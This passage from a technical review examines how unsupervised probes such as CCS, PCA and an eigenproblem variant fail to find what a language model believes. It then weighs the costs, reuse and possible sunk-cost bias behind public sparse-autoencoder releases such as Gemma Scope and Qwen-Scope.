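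They also used LIAR, a set of political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles of many PCA directions. CCS, ordinary PCA and random probes all failed in the same way, so testing all three added little. Bootstrapped prompting also failed this way, which was more informative because it is quite unlike CCS.

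The second test used one-sided training data. CCS was designed for a balanced set, but someone who collects examples of a model's work may have mostly correct ones. When every maths solution in the training set was correct, CCS and PCA both did significantly worse. This is because of the normalisation step. If the "Yes" text is true in every pair, the average "Yes" activation includes the effect of being true, so subtracting that average removes this effect along with the effect of the word itself. When every solution was incorrect, both methods did about as well as with balanced data, or better, although by the same reasoning they should have failed. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising.

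The third test mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling ones to the politics. To measure this, the researchers calculated

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(g − p)²]

where G and P are the scores for maths and politics, and g and p are their averages. The table shows how it works with invented scores.

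| Behaviour | Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident only about maths | 1 or −1 | 0 | 100% |
| Equally confident about both | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 | 50% |
| Sorts statements by subject | 0.8 or 1.2 | −0.8 or −1.2 | 2% |

Every method that lacked labels for the task itself scored below 60%, but here the failures did differ. CCS separated the examples by the dataset they came from, which has nothing to do with truth. Bootstrapped prompting judged the maths well but treated political opinions as facts. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' summary of the work, reports that prompting labelled all the politically liberal answers correct. Someone trying to repair either method would want to know which failure had occurred.

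No method did well on all three tests. The researchers also tried an earlier fix for CCS and PCA that groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, but it did not noticeably help against the professor's opinion. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, since people would use these methods mainly where nobody knows the right answers. The known failures of CCS are therefore worth keeping as tests even if nobody uses CCS again.

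### The eigenproblem version

CCS is also an awkward baseline because its result depends on where training starts. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran it from 30 random starting points on Llama 2 7B. On one set of questions, about whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%.

Schouten and Bloem first examined what each half of the CCS loss contributes. On five datasets where CCS did well, average accuracies were 81% to 100% when training on the confidence term alone and 60% to 70% on the consistency term alone. The confidence term must do more than stop a probe from outputting 0.5 every time, because accuracy did not recover when they blocked that solution by other means. They found that the confidence term also draws the search towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Without it, CCS can settle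 on a direction along which the activations barely vary, where the scores are consistent only because they are all close to zero.

They solved this problem by measuring consistency relative to the variation. PCA on the pairs maximises E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY], where X and Y are the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts. One of their two new versions keeps only the last term, −2E[XY]. The invented example below compares two directions on four pairs.

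| Direction | Scores (X, Y) | PCA's total | −2E[XY] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large but unrelated scores | (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) | 8 | 0 |
| Smaller but opposite scores | (1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 4 | 2 |

PCA chooses the first direction, which does not indicate which text is true, while the new version chooses the second. It finds the best direction by solving an eigenproblem, a standard calculation that works directly from the data and needs no random start. It also returns a ranked list of further directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the two sides of the pairs oppose each other along it.

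The next table shows accuracy in per cent on five of the nine datasets. For CCS, it shows the median over the 30 runs. The researchers read the activations at either the answer word or the full stop after it.

| Dataset | CCS, answer word | PCA, answer word | Eigenproblem, answer word | CCS, full stop | PCA, full stop | Eigenproblem, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 | 93 |
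| Cities | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 | 93 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 89 |
| Causes and effects (COPA) | 55 | 54 | 53 | 47 | 49 | 48 |

At the full stop, PCA was close to chance on three datasets where CCS was over 90% accurate. PCA found a good direction for each dataset but ranked it second or fourth, behind directions with more variance. This is the clearest evidence that CCS can do something PCA on the same pairs cannot.

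### A better probe with the old problem

The eigenproblem version removes the dependence on luck, but it still doesn't achieve the original aim of finding what a model believes. On COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, its top direction tracked whether an answer was pleasant. When the event was a host serving dinner, it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second direction, which was 70% accurate, probably tracked truth, but the researchers needed the labels to find that out.

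On COPA, two eigenvalues stood out from the rest, which suggested that the pairs differed in more than one way. A user without labels could treat this as a warning. On the Amazon reviews, only one stood out. That pattern is only weakly reassuring, because a professor's opinion might be so prominent that its direction stood out alone. Schouten and Bloem did not test their method on distractions of that kind.

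They also suggest that CCS's tendency to find features other than truth, originally seen as a fault, can be an advantage because it makes the method more widely applicable. In their main example, they reproduced an earlier finding that a model represents the truth of a sentence and the presence of a negation in a shared set of directions. They knew which features they had varied, so they could tell what each direction meant. Someone using the method to explore unfamiliar data would have to work that out from examples, as users of SAEs do.

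### Whether CCS is still worth running

The results at the full stop suggest that the apparent ties in performance between CCS and PCA may not hold at every token. Mallen and colleagues and Canavan and colleagues both read activations at the answer word, where Schouten and Bloem found the two methods most alike. A study that uses only the answer word gains little from including CCS beyond continuity with earlier papers. In a study that uses other tokens, leaving CCS out could make a new method look better than it is, because CCS might succeed where PCA fails.

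Even there, the eigenproblem version would usually be the better choice. It matched CCS wherever CCS was reliable, and it doesn't have to be run thirty times to check whether the first result was luck. Researchers would still need to run random probes and a probe trained with labels alongside it.

Researchers' use of CCS as a comparison method is also weak evidence that it is valuable for its original purpose. A treatment can be useful for comparison without being effective, as placebos are in drug trials. The most useful thing later researchers took from CCS was the list of ways to make it fail, and its critics deserve most of the credit for that list.

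## Shared tools and money already spent

CCS takes little compute because it trains only a small probe. SAEs are expensive to train, but a few organisations have already paid to train large collections and let anyone download them. This past investment may help explain why researchers keep finding new uses for SAEs. If so, they could be committing the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it.

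### The public stock of SAEs

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in August 2024, about half a year before the main negative results. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explained that the high cost of training a full set of SAEs was holding back research outside industry. Their set took more than a fifth of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, its largest language model of 2020. They also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (more than 22 million gigabytes).

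Goodfire, an interpretability company, released SAEs for two of Meta's Llama models in January 2025, according to Kempf and colleagues. The first negative results appeared at about the same time. Goodfire already used these SAEs in a product and hoped that publishing them would speed up research. It mentioned promising early work on steering, jailbreak protection and interpretable classifiers. These uses are close to the headline aims, so Goodfire was not yet repurposing them.

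The largest release, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, came in December 2025, nine months after its team had judged that the field was probably over-invested in SAEs. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data for the release, roughly five times as much as before, and trained more than a trillion parameters. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team acknowledged that it had given SAE research a lower priority, but still hoped that others would find SAEs useful.

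McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) give a more specific reason in the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper. They were responding to a "surge" of work that used SAEs to trace how a model reaches an answer in several steps. The collection therefore also includes transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, so that researchers can follow how one latent leads to another. McDougall and colleagues were less excited about new SAE designs, and they list SAEs' performance against simple baselines on practical tasks as an open problem.

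In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope*, a collection of SAEs. According to AI Beat (2026), a site that covers AI research, one set has 81,920 latents in each of 64 layers, or more than five million for a single model. The team presents SAEs as tools for developers. AI Beat lists four uses: steering, detecting toxic text, finding duplicate test questions and discouraging unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning. SAEs had done badly at steering and detection a year earlier.

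A month later, He, Wang and colleagues released Qwen3-Instruct SAE, another collection for Qwen models. They reasoned that SAEs are expensive to train and that few are publicly available. But a shortage of public SAEs justifies making more only if people need them.

| Release | Date | Language models | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) | Over 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents, covering only a few layers of the largest model |
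| Goodfire's SAEs | January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | One layer of each model |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Ten Gemma 3 models (up to 27 billion parameters) | SAEs and transcoders for every layer |
| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 14 groups of SAEs |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | June 2026 | Three Qwen3 models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) | Every layer of the two smaller models and some layers of the largest |

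Many people use these collections through Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs from many groups. Visitors can search the latents, read their labels and steer some of the models without installing anything.

Individuals also release SAEs. In *60 Layers of Interpretability*, Kruger published SAEs for all 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B, with 43,008 latents per layer. The release includes labels for only 50 latents per layer, so anyone who wants to search the whole dictionary still has to pay for most of the labelling.

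### Using an SAE and training one

Whether to use an existing SAE and whether to train a new one are separate decisions. Suppose that training an SAE costs $100,000 and each use then costs $10, while an equally good alternative, such as a pipeline of prompts, costs $60 per use. An existing SAE saves $50 every time it is used, but a new one has to be used 2,000 times to recover the cost of training it. The sixfold difference in cost per use is within the range that Jiang and colleagues reported for comparing models. They counted only the tokens each method used, so their figures leave out what Goodfire had spent on training the SAE.

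Each use of the SAE saves $50. Someone who has to train it first recovers the cost after

100,000 / (60 − 10) = 2,000 uses

Someone who can download it saves money from the first use.

| Uses | Free SAE | Newly trained SAE | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $100,010 | $60 |
| 500 | $5,000 | $105,000 | $30,000 |
| 2,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |

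The original developer's spending doesn't affect whether the free SAE is worth using. It would be just as good a bargain if training it had cost $10 million, and users should still abandon it if the alternative's price fell to $8. A fall to $20 would leave the free SAE worth using but raise the number of uses needed to justify training a new one from 2,000 to 10,000. The price of running language models has tended to fall, so such a drop is a real risk for anyone planning to train an SAE.

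The comparison also depends on the two methods being equally good. If each use of the SAE yields two true hypotheses and each use of the alternative yields 15, a true hypothesis costs $5 with the SAE and $4 with the alternative, even though the SAE itself is free.

An SAE must also be used enough to justify its cost before it goes out of date, and how long it stays useful depends on the task. Someone who studies headlines or chatbot responses can use almost any reader model, so an SAE for a Llama model from early 2025 may stay useful for years. An auditor who wants to examine a new model's activations needs an SAE for that model. Publicly available SAEs cover only open models, and each new generation of models needs a new set. People who use SAEs to study text instead of models therefore benefit most from past spending.

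The 2,000 uses can be spread across many people. Suppose 200 research groups would each use the SAE ten times. Each group would save $500, so none would spend $100,000 on training. An organisation that trained one SAE and gave it away would save the groups $100,000 in total, which just covers the cost. Lieberum and colleagues justified Gemma Scope in much the same way, and the argument is sound if enough people have uses for the SAEs that alternatives would not serve as cheaply.

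### How sensible reuse can mislead

Researchers tend to study what free tools allow, which can distort the picture of what a method is good for even when everyone's choices are sensible. Jiang and colleagues used Goodfire's SAE through an online service that accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so they analysed only texts shorter than that. They also found no existing label for about 4,000 of the SAE's latents, and suggest that Goodfire may have removed many harmful features. If so, an auditor using the same free labels would be missing some of the most important labels.

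The negative results depend on free tools as well. DeepMind's team tested SAEs on Gemma 2 because it had already trained Gemma Scope, and Jørgensen and Hansen used the same collection when they partly rebutted the steering results. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) still compared a new training method with Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, although Google had by then released two newer generations of Gemma. Sharing the same SAEs makes results easier to compare, but it also means that much of what researchers know about SAEs, good and bad, comes from one family of small models.

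Teaching reinforces these habits. DeepMind announced that ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety research, would switch its exercises from Gemma Scope to Gemma Scope 2. Newcomers who learn interpretability with these SAEs will probably think of them first when choosing a project.

Free tools also affect how many papers researchers publish about each method. Suppose SAEs and a rival method each produce a publishable result in one attempt out of ten. Because the SAEs are free to download, researchers make 300 attempts with them and only 30 with the rival. They publish 30 papers on SAEs and three on the rival, and a reader who counts papers will think SAEs are far better, although the success rates are the same.

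Jiang and colleagues compared models using a Goodfire SAE on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, and Kempf and colleagues used the same SAE to compare models. Kempf and colleagues were testing Jiang and colleagues' method against prompting, which gave them good reason to use it. Their choice therefore doesn't show that a second team preferred SAEs for model diffing.

Neuronpedia gives another hint that availability and publication go together. When it began hosting that SAE, it said this was "by popular demand" and "just in time for your ICLR rebuttals". ICLR is a machine-learning conference, and rebuttals are authors' replies to reviewers, who often ask for more experiments.

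Research on SAEs continued after March 2025. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites many SAE papers from 2026, on subjects from filtering training data to the theoretical limits of the method. Comparing the number of papers before and after the negative results would show little about the effect of those results, because the whole field may have grown, some projects were already under way, and a paper criticising SAEs would count the same as one recommending them. Comparing similar language models with and without free SAEs would be more informative. If SAE papers mostly study models with free SAEs, and researchers use other methods for the same tasks on other models, availability explains much of the method's popularity.

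### Would anyone build it today?

One way to tell sensible reuse from the sunk-cost fallacy is to ask whether anyone would build the tool today for the new task alone. Movva and colleagues did this for hypothesis generation. They could have looked for an existing SAE, but they trained two small ones specifically to find out what makes people click on headlines. Past spending on Gemma Scope can't explain that choice.

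Another example is *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a set of 64 SAEs trained entirely on programming text. Its developer made them to help train a draft model, which speeds up a larger model by guessing its next words. These examples show that some people expect SAEs to repay their cost at a new task, though they may have misjudged the new investment.

Finding faults in a dataset probably doesn't justify training a new SAE, since an ordinary probe can do the job. DeepMind's success with its existing SAEs is therefore weak evidence for spending more on new ones. It would be a sunk cost fallacy to train a new SAE for this task because the old ones had been so expensive, or to keep using an old one after something cheaper and equally good became available.

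The test is too strict when applied to one task at a time, because a tool may be worth building for five tasks together even if none of them would justify it alone. In that case, the test should cover everything people now expect the tool to do, except the tasks it has already failed.

Gemma Scope 2 is the hardest case, because it was a large new investment by a team that had become pessimistic about the method. The sunk-cost fallacy doesn't seem a likely explanation. According to an earlier Google DeepMind progress update, the team's two main goals had once been scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic properties. A team unwilling to write off its investment would have kept pursuing them. Its past work made the new collection cheaper, since McDougall and colleagues adapted the old training code and mostly kept the old procedure. Considering such savings is not a fallacy, because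 they reduce future spending.

The team's stated reason, that other researchers were using SAEs more, is the right kind of reason because it concerns the future. But demand for something free is weak evidence of its value. The researchers who used the first Gemma Scope did not have to decide whether it was worth a fifth of GPT-3's training computation. It would be stronger evidence if several of them were willing to help pay for the next collection, or had tried prompts and probes first and found them inadequate. Tracing a model's steps may be the best justification for the new collection, because a linear probe doesn't show how one concept leads to another. If so, the decision to build Gemma Scope 2 is little evidence of whether people would pay for SAEs to generate hypotheses or compare models.

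### Cheaper dictionaries

If a method is useful but too expensive, an obvious response is to make it cheaper. Smith and colleagues suggested looking for cheaper SAEs or other clustering methods, and thought the saving might justify somewhat lower quality.

The earlier example shows how much this could help. Suppose that a cheap SAE costs $5,000 to train, and that each use costs $15 instead of $10 because someone has to discard more bad labels. It recovers its cost after

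5,000 / (60 − 15) ≈ 111 uses

The $100,000 SAE saves another $5 per use, so it becomes the better choice only after 19,000 uses. The cheap SAE costs least for any number of uses between those two figures.

Some SAEs can already be made with less training. DeepMind found that fine-tuning an existing SAE on chat data worked about as well as training a new one, and it used this approach for the chat versions of Gemma 3. The programming SAEs for Qwen were trained on 110 million tokens each, while even the smallest SAEs in the first Gemma Scope were trained on 4 billion. Training on a narrow subject may be enough for a narrow task, but an SAE trained on code will probably miss concepts that rarely appear there.

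A rough comparison using Movva and colleagues' figures for the speeches in Congress puts the cost of each significant hypothesis at about two cents with BERTopic, an ordinary clustering method, and about one cent with the cheapest version of the SAE method. A small SAE for one kind of text can therefore compete with clustering on price as well as quality.

That SAE was trained on embeddings of the speeches, so it would not help someone examine a large model's activations. McDougall and colleagues still describe a full set of SAEs for that purpose as costly compared with probes or steering vectors.
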